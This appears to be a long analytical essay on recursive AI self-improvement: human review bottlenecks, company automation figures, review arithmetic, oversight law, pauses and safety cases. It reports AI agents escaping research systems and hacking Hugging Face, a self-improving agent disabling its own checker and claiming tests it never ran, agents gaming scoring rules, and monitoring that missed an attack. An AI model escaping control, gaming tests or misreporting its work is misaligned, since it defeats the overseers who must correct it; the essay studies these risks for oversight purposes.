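| None | 1.25× | 12.5× | 125× | None |

Cutting the time people take to make decisions from two days to half a day would shorten the original cycle by only 15%. Once the machine is ten times faster, the same cut would shorten the cycle by more than half.

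Hiring more reviewers helps mainly with changes that don't depend on each other. Ten reviewers can consider ten times as many of these as one can, and a company can run thousands of agents in parallel to keep them busy. But when each change builds on the one before, reviewers have to approve them one after another, so adding reviewers doesn't speed up the chain. Recursive self-improvement depends on such chains, since each gain has to be in place before it can help with the next.

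### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research their models do. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its products and systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

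The company's engineers now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, as the arithmetic predicts. A Claude reviewer therefore reads every proposed change as well.

Claude does best where people have already set the goal and decided how to score it. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. In a more open-ended test, agents had to find out how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.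 But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, and asked its models what they would have done. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A company that left these decisions to the models would avoid some of its researchers' mistakes but lose many of their good choices.

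In September Anthropic published a broader measure. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 in 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4 Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL4 or at AL3, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

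The 26% doesn't measure speed. If Claude did that part of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The collaborative work has presumably sped up too, but the scale doesn't show by how much, or how long Claude waits for its supervisors.

OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring how often people have to step in. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked. As recently as May, the agents had worked fewer total hours than the researchers. But on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half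 of the agents' successes over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

An intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon's work, and OpenAI doesn't report how long each one took. Even a one-line correction can delay the work by hours if the agent stops at midnight with a question and the researcher reads it the next morning. So the number of interventions shows that the agents still need people, but not how much faster they would be if they didn't.

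All of these figures are self-reported, and AI systems did some of the grading. A Claude judge chose the better suggestions, and an automatic classifier at OpenAI decided which tasks had succeeded. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how much automation actually happens. They propose that companies also report measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff.

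On 5 November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an outside estimate of the overall effect. It estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to a summary by the educational organisation Globaia. Anthropic's own figure was lower, mainly because METR included newer models that the company hadn't released. METR added that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. A single assessment also can't show whether the doubling will last.

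Eight times as much code and perhaps four times as much output per person had therefore produced, at most, about twice the progress. These numbers come from different months, and the first two are probably too high, but we would expect a gap like this if part of the process hadn't sped up. If two-thirds of the work went four times as fast and the remaining third took as long as before, the overall pace would exactly double. The unchanged third could be people making decisions, but it could also be experiments waiting for chips.

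### How one company dealt with the queue

Better evidence on the human part comes from a mid-sized business software firm that doesn't build AI models. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (packages of code changes that a developer submits for others to review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the firm's records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

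The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. AI probably doesn't account for all of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to the tools. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. AI use grew far more than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

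The firm had also grown, and it now had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The number of reviewers had risen only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to review. If they had kept reading everything as before, they would have held up the work. Instead, people reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while software reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. People left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%.

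This is roughly the move from the first row of the table to the second. People would have slowed the firm down considerably if they had kept doing the same job, but their job changed without anyone having to announce that review was becoming optional. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so the firm had no obvious reason to stop this shift.

Public code projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review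 rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

### Computing power as a rival bottleneck

The ten-day example assumed that a better model speeds up all eight of the machine's days. In AI research, much of that time may go on training runs and other experiments, whose length depends on how fast the chips run. Suppose experiments take five of the eight days and only the other three become ten times faster. The cycle then takes 7.3 days, which is 1.4 times faster than before. Cutting human decisions to half a day would make it 1.7 times faster, and removing people altogether would make it only 1.9 times faster, so people would be a minor cause of delay in such a laboratory.

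It is unclear how close this is to the truth at a leading company. One estimate for 2024 suggests that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its models. Experiments therefore matter a great deal, but the estimate doesn't measure how long a typical researcher waits for one. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since its records began in January 2025. It says it also had much more computing power by then, so faster coding can't explain the whole increase. The company expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

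Money can partly relieve this bottleneck. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending has grown about fourfold each year, and OpenAI's threefold. Better models also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, which creates a separate feedback loop. But data centres also need land, electricity and local consent. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

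A company can remove a human decision from its process in an afternoon, but building a data centre takes far longer. This may be why the pressure to speed up falls first on human decisions, even where chips cause more of the delay.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A faster cycle isn't necessarily one that keeps getting faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate without any further growth in staff or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

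$$r \cdot e \cdot c > 1$$

where $c$ is how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms, $e$ how strongly research effort responds to capabilities, and $r$ how strongly algorithms respond to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues put $r$ at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On this scale $c$ is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. $e$ therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means that each additional point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. At that threshold, 4.5 points make research about twice as productive, which is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last one did.

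To see how close the companies are, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI made no difference to productivity at the start and accepted the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported later. Spread evenly over 16 points, this comes to

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% a point. An algorithm twice as efficient would then make research only about one and a half times as productive, and each doubling would take longer than the one before. Progress has not in fact slowed in this way, because the companies keep adding people and chips.

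Cunningham and colleagues admit that this calculation is rough. The fourfold gain is very likely too high, and it describes engineers' own work rather than research as a whole, so the true average was probably below 9%. But an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise, and they think the effect of each point has been increasing, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average is.

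People affect this calculation mainly through $e$. If a model can write code but can't judge which ideas are worth testing, improving its coding helps less and less until its human colleagues become the limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats delay separately from the strength of the loop. A reviewer who takes two days to approve a good change postpones its benefit, but rejecting the change eliminates it. If the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, slow reviewers would prolong the acceleration but not prevent it.

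Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then stop. AI is likely to help most with the parts of research whose results are easy to test, and some of these have little room for improvement. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double in speed. Once AI has made those gains, progress depends again on the parts it can't do well. These early gains would also be the easiest to automate fully, because an automatic test can replace the person.

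### Improving together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement, in which people and AI do the research together, would lead to superintelligence faster as well as more safely than AI that improves itself alone.

The claim about speed is compatible with the table above, in which the row without people is always the fastest, because the table assumes that every cycle is equally useful, whoever makes the decisions. In the laboratory where experiments take five days, removing people shortens the cycle from 7.3 days to 5.3. If the machine's choices of experiment then produce useful results less than 73% as often as the people's did, each useful result takes longer than before. Good judgement is especially valuable when chips are scarce, because a badly chosen experiment wastes days of computing. The interventions at OpenAI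 and the 127 well-chosen steps at Anthropic suggest that people still contribute judgement of this kind.

An assistant could also help people decide faster, for instance by setting out the evidence for and against a change. If this cut the two days to half a day without making the decisions worse, the original example would run 7.7 times as fast with a machine ten times as fast. Removing people would make it 12.5 times as fast, so the laboratory could keep them and still have more than half that speed.

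With a machine a hundred times as fast, though, the comparison is 17 times against 125. This is the main weakness of the case for co-improvement. The case is strongest now, while machines are only moderately fast and people often choose better, but both conditions could change. Mythos Preview did better than earlier models at correcting researchers' wrong turns, and the agents that studied weak supervision needed people only to set the problem and the scoring. Anthropic also says that most progress in AI comes from trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, laboratories may not need much of the judgement that people are best at.

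Collaborative AI is also unlikely to stay collaborative. A good research partner can propose experiments and interpret results, and a model would need the same skills to work alone. A company that built such a partner could run it in a loop without people whenever a competitor got ahead, much as Tallinn expected people to do with tools. The claim about safety is easier to defend, because people who take part in the research have more chances to notice a problem and stop. But they have to understand what they approve, which is harder if they have half a day to make a decision that takes two.

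### Slowing down on purpose

If removing people could make AI development too fast to control, companies could decide in advance what pace is too fast. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, did this with two thresholds. A model would reach "High" if it helped each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research. One sign of reaching Critical was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Another was an agent that did research better than any human scientist. At the Critical level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time had similar markers, including a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher.

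In the ten-day example, the work can't take less than a fifth of the original time if people keep their two days. A laboratory that worked this way could approach OpenAI's Critical speed but never exceed it, while one that cut the decisions to half a day could exceed it with the same model. The speed of progress therefore depends partly on how a company organises its work. A rule based on speed alone could miss a dangerous model in a cautious laboratory, which is a good reason to have the second sign as well.

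The best-documented pause resulted from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken out of its research systems and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI shut down the service on which its models trained by trial and error, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, though some other research continued.

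On 7 August OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models but rose by 17.2% for other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that when a company restricts one use of computing power, the power flows to other uses. A pause on one model may therefore do little to slow research as a whole, although it can still keep the most dangerous model out of use while engineers fix the safeguards.

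A pause also means giving up more improvement when the cycle is faster. With a cycle of 2.8 days, a two-week pause means missing five rounds of improvement. With no people in the loop and a machine a hundred times as fast, it means missing 175. The company therefore has the most to lose by pausing when its process is fastest, which is also when outsiders would most want it to pause.

Companies also worry about what their competitors would do in the meantime. Anthropic said in June that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead. It expected to slow down or pause if others near the front did so too and could prove it. Several companies in several countries would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Compliance would be hard to prove because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A company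 that secretly continued could take the lead.

The debate became much more public in September, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* quotes his widely shared post, in which he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

 *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) sets this beside the website of a new company that describes its staff as pioneers of "safe, self-improving superintelligence".

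A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay that called for government regulation and asked the industry to support a broader slowdown. Ghaffary describes the reactions for Bloomberg in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted slower development, but he and Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, argued that AI companies would set a safe pace on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe.

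Neither Huang nor Amodei is a neutral judge, because Huang's company sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle, and a slowdown might help Amodei's company keep its place among the leaders. More substantial arguments against slowing down include Anthropic's own concern that the least careful developers would catch up. OpenAI also argues that automated research could make AI safer, and gives this as one of its reasons for pursuing such research, though it concedes that it can't assume safety research will keep pace with what its models can do.

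The second argument depends on how much of the automated research concerns safety. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, according to Mint. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* adds that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. Even so, speeding up all research equally would widen the absolute gap between safety and capabilities work. A slowdown would help safety research catch up only if the companies slowed their other research more, for example by moving the freed computing power to safety work.

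Outsiders can't easily check whether people in the loop slow self-improvement. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusions. By mid-November, Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, newer versions of two companies' leading models.

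## Can people in the loop control what is being changed?

Requiring a person to approve every change slows self-improvement, and the delay is worthwhile only if it prevents harm. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky left open what people gain, and how much, by having someone approve an AI's suggestions. In one of his examples, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, tells a player to move her pawn or lose the game. If she asks why, the full answer is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. In another, a more advanced program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no one can check that the protein will fold as the program predicts. In both cases, a person can reject the suggestion but has nothing to base the decision on.

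Part of Yudkowsky's question has a fairly precise answer. Let $p$ be the share of proposed changes that are harmful, $a_h$ the chance that a reviewer approves a harmful change, and $a_g$ the chance that she approves a good one. Among the changes she approves, the odds of harm are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{a_h}{a_g}$$

Suppose that 0.5% of the coding assistant's changes are harmful, and that its reviewer approves 20% of the harmful changes and 95% of the good ones. The ratio of these approval rates is about 0.21, so the odds that an approved change is harmful are about a fifth of what they were before review. If she approves everything or rejects changes at random, the ratio is 1 and her review only adds delay.

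If the assistant learns to describe harmful changes in whatever way wins approval, $a_h$ will move closer to $a_g$.

### When approval controls anything

Whether a reviewer can tell good changes from harmful ones depends on her circumstances as well as her skill. Approval gives her real control only under five conditions:

1. She understands the change. The researchers who ran the Darwin Gödel Machine could see that an edit had disabled their checker only because they knew what the deleted markers were for.
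2. She has time to examine it.
3. She has evidence that the system didn't supply. The same program once reported passing six tests that it had never run, and a reviewer who relied on its log would have believed it.
4. She can refuse. An engineer whose manager counts approved changes can reject one in theory, but she may not feel free to do so often.
5. She can undo the change if a fault appears later.

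Being able to undo a change can partly make up for failures in the other conditions, as long as someone notices the fault and the damage is slow. It doesn't help when the damage can't be reversed, such as when a program has already sent a customer's files to a stranger.

The National Law Review identifies three assumptions behind current rules for AI: overseers understand the system, tests show how it will behave in use, and a person makes a decision while it can still affect the outcome. It argues that agents weaken the first two assumptions and recursive self-improvement weakens the third, because the current system may make the most important decisions about the next one.

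A review that fails these conditions probably won't last. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi predicts that people will remove the human from the loop once the human no longer contributes. It can be hard to tell when a reviewer has stopped contributing. A reviewer who hasn't rejected anything for a month may be approving changes unread, or the changes may all have been good.

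### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a large company's coding assistant proposes 1,000 changes a day, and five of them are harmful. Reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful ones stop four and miss one. If each review takes five minutes, reviewing all 1,000 takes about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people.

The assistant then starts proposing eight times as many changes, which matches the rise in code per engineer that Anthropic reported. To review them all as carefully as before, the company would need more than 80 people. If it kept the original staff, they would have less than 40 seconds to review each change.

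| Changes a day | How people review them | Harmful changes | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All, catching 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 8,000 | All, catching 80% | 40 | 8 |
| 8,000 | All, but in a hurry, catching 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 8,000 | A random 1,000, catching 80% of the harmful ones among them | 40 | 36 |
| 8,000 | All, catching 97.5% | 40 | 1 |

Even if reviewers still miss just one in five harmful changes, eight get through each day instead of one. To get back to one, they would have to miss only one in 40.

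Reading a random sample carefully does worst here, because 35 of the 40 harmful changes are among the 7,000 that nobody reads. A sample is much more useful if the company can pick out the riskier changes. If the 1,000 most suspicious changes include 30 of the harmful ones, reviewers catch 24 and miss 16, which is better than hurrying through everything. Some selection is unavoidable anyway. Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer doesn't need its owner's permission each time it reallocates memory.

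False alarms may also make reviewers less attentive. The reviewer who approves 95% of good changes rejects about 50 good ones out of 1,000, along with the four harmful ones, so more than nine in ten of her rejections are mistakes. Her colleagues will complain about them, and she may respond by rejecting fewer changes.

The harmful changes also accumulate. Suppose the company takes 30 days on average to find and undo one. If one gets through each day, about 30 will be in place at any time, and if eight get through, about 240 will be. Finding and undoing them twice as fast would halve both numbers, so a company with overworked reviewers may gain as much from better monitoring as from better review.

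A company could add an automatic reviewer, as Anthropic has done. If it also catches 80%, only eight of the 40 harmful changes reach human reviewers, and if they catch 80% of those, fewer than two get through. But this assumes that people are as good at spotting the changes the automatic reviewer missed as they are at spotting others. If the remaining eight are the difficult ones and people catch only two, six get through.

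These rates are hypothetical, and outsiders would struggle to replace them with real ones. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say there is no systematic reporting on how much of AI companies' research is automated.

### How good are human reviewers?

People often trust automated advice too much, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied it in 1999 with a simulated flight. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They did worse on the monitoring task than participants without the aid. They missed events that the aid didn't report, and followed its advice even when the advice contradicted their training and accurate instruments.

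People seem to be overconfident about code they write with AI. In a 2022 study by Perry and colleagues, people who programmed with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Current models write much better code than that assistant did, but this doesn't prevent overconfidence, because reviewers who rarely find mistakes have even less reason to look for them.

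Developers at the business software firm that He and colleagues studied did not reverse a larger share of changes after people began reviewing fewer of them. Software may have taken over the useful part of the review, or the human reviews may never have caught much. Developers only reverse changes whose faults they notice, so the figures wouldn't include a security flaw that nobody has found yet.

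Expert reviewers do much better when they know the subject well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

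They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting when a model is working with unfamiliar data. When these failed, it concluded that nothing inside the model could help. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the same question, called this "a huge leap". He also found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important" in the agent's paper, even though the researchers had asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly.

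Nguyen and the other reviewer met nearly all the conditions for meaningful approval. They had spent months on the same questions, their own unpublished findings gave them independent evidence, and nobody needed them to approve. Ordinary reviewers have fewer of these advantages. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it had accepted.

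Expert review of this kind is hard to scale up. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review needed an expert and took days. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own methods. Most importantly, the papers were poor, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results. Rejecting a poor paper with openly reported weaknesses is easier than finding one harmful line in otherwise good code.

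The experiment also tested automatic review. The agents could send drafts to a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later criticised, but it listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool was much more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Someone who read only those reports would have formed a more favourable impression than the full set of reviews supported, so a person overseeing the system needs evidence that the system didn't choose.

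Both papers deserved rejection, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the automatic reviewer recognised poor work or rejected everything. In terms of the earlier formula, they had some evidence that $a_h$ was low but none about $a_g$.

### Supervising a stronger system

Reviewers may eventually have to judge work they can't fully understand. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes *scalable oversight* as the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their evaluators. Researchers can study this problem now by using a weak model in place of the human evaluator.

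Anthropic's agents worked on a version of this problem when they studied how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains the measure they tried to improve. A weak model trains a strong one by giving it examples of good answers, and the score is

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{trained strong model} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{best possible strong model} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

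Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80% with ideal training. If the strong model reaches 75%, training has recovered three quarters of the gap.

The agents' score of 0.97 is encouraging, but their method, which they developed on chat tasks, did less well on other tasks. It recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. The result on a full-sized model, Claude Sonnet 4, was disappointing, which Anthropic thinks may be because it tried only one idea and scored it in a simple way.

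The experiment also had a second layer of supervision, in which people checked the agents. This layer is more relevant to whether people can control self-improvement, and the people did fairly well. One agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether some code was correct, but it ran the code and used the result instead. The researchers detected both shortcuts and disqualified the entries.

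Both shortcuts are easy to understand once someone looks at the method, but Anthropic can report only the shortcuts it found. It warns that the agents' ideas might later become much harder to check, leading to an "alien science". It also expects the main bottleneck in this kind of research to move from having ideas to evaluating them, which would make the reviewer's job both more important and more difficult.

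A reviewer may be able to help improve work that she can't judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model suggests revisions to a stronger model's answers instead of labeling or grading them. Good suggestions improved the stronger model's results on tests of reasoning and alignment. A programmer could do the same for an assistant whose code she doesn't fully understand, for instance by asking what happens if a file is missing. But to control what the assistant installs, she still has to decide whether the revised version is safe.

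People can also catch problems by watching what a system does, without understanding how it works. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways earlier tests had not revealed. The company withdrew access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Monitoring whole sequences is useful because each step can look harmless. But monitoring can fail. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside systems in July 2026, the company didn't notice until one of the targets began tracking the attack, according to the National Law Review.

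### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to putting these conditions into law. When its rules for high-risk AI systems take effect, companies will have to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The article mentions automation bias, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't generally require evidence from outside the system. A company could therefore comply with it and still give a reviewer 40 seconds for each change.

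Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably doesn't apply to most self-improvement inside a laboratory. The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by what people use it for, such as hiring or lending, and editing AI code isn't one of the listed uses. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system on the market or into service. A laboratory whose staff use an agent every day may already have put it into service, so the exemption might not cover everything. Even then, Article 14 would apply only if the use counted as high-risk.

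The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and California has its own law on frontier AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies both. The company assesses risks from models it has released and, "in some cases", from models it uses internally. For internal models, the risk is that a model will get around the people or systems overseeing it. This risk is relevant to self-improving systems, but a duty to assess it doesn't require a person to approve each change.

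The National Law Review suggests a more direct rule, under which companies would classify systems by how independently they act and require documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build its successor. A named senior person would answer for each highly autonomous system, as supervisors at brokerage firms do for trading software. That person would need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when to.

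If the rule covered every edit, it could require 8,000 signatures a day, by the arithmetic above. It would work better if a company needed approval before letting a system start modifying itself, and again before a major new version. A named person also has more reason to insist on the time and evidence she needs, because she will have to answer for the result.

Illinois has taken a different approach with an audit law, SB 315. An audit normally examines what a company has already done, so it can reveal that reviewers approve everything unread, but it can't stop a particular change. OpenAI wants a similar national law that would replace state laws on the same risks. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company proposed in June 2026 that a federal agency's job should be to evaluate the most capable models and recommend precautions, but "not to approve or block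 deployments". In September, OpenAI proposed international standards, including some for human oversight of automated research. These wouldn't automatically create licences or approval requirements either, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

### Outside assessors

In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, which it presents as part of keeping that commitment. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes what each will do. Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the quality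 of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the company's models.

The assessors have the expertise to understand what they see, and their access to training data, unreleased models and monitoring records gives them far more evidence than outsiders usually get. But OpenAI has to agree to what they examine. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the most likely to be used to help build the next model.

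Sam Altman had promised to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and thezvi argues that these agreements fall well short of that promise. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI made similar criticisms. They aren't neutral, but the published terms support their criticism about access. Assessors could still influence the company through public reports, which a competitor or a legislator may read.

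### Safety cases

When there are too many changes to review individually, people can review the process that produces them. The usual document for this is a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

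In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. It says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models change too unpredictably for arguments as rigorous as those in aviation. In November, OpenAI announced that it had begun using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model also has to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release.

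For the people who decide, this is a large improvement on approving edits one at a time. A few of them can spend days on one argument about a whole run. The guidelines also deal with several of the conditions for meaningful approval:

- *Refusal.* The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each review the safety case, and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from a Chinese technology site. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
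- *Evidence.* The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes manual checks of training data and records of agents' actions that the agents can't alter afterwards.
- *Undoing.* Developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance to train or grade another model, so that they can remove its effects.

People within the company still provide the evidence and hold the power to refuse. IT之家 reports that the managers in charge of a run should also be accountable for its safety case, partly through their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but they presumably also want the run to succeed. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that power isn't concentrated at one level of management. He supports the guidelines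 but doubts that following all of them would prove a sufficiently advanced system safe, partly because a list of known dangers can omit the most important one.

The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. If an agent rewrites its own harness, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, no training takes place, so the guidelines don't require a safety case. The reviews OpenAI described in November would apply when the agent first went into internal use, but an agent that edits itself may be quite different a month later. A company could close this gap by repeating the review after a set number of edits, or whenever the agent gains a new ability.

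At the end of November OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This is a sensible place to start, since reviewers can't judge changes to a system whose behaviour they can't monitor. But OpenAI also suggests setting the limits partly by how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify its published figures on this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

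## How could a self-improving system be misused?

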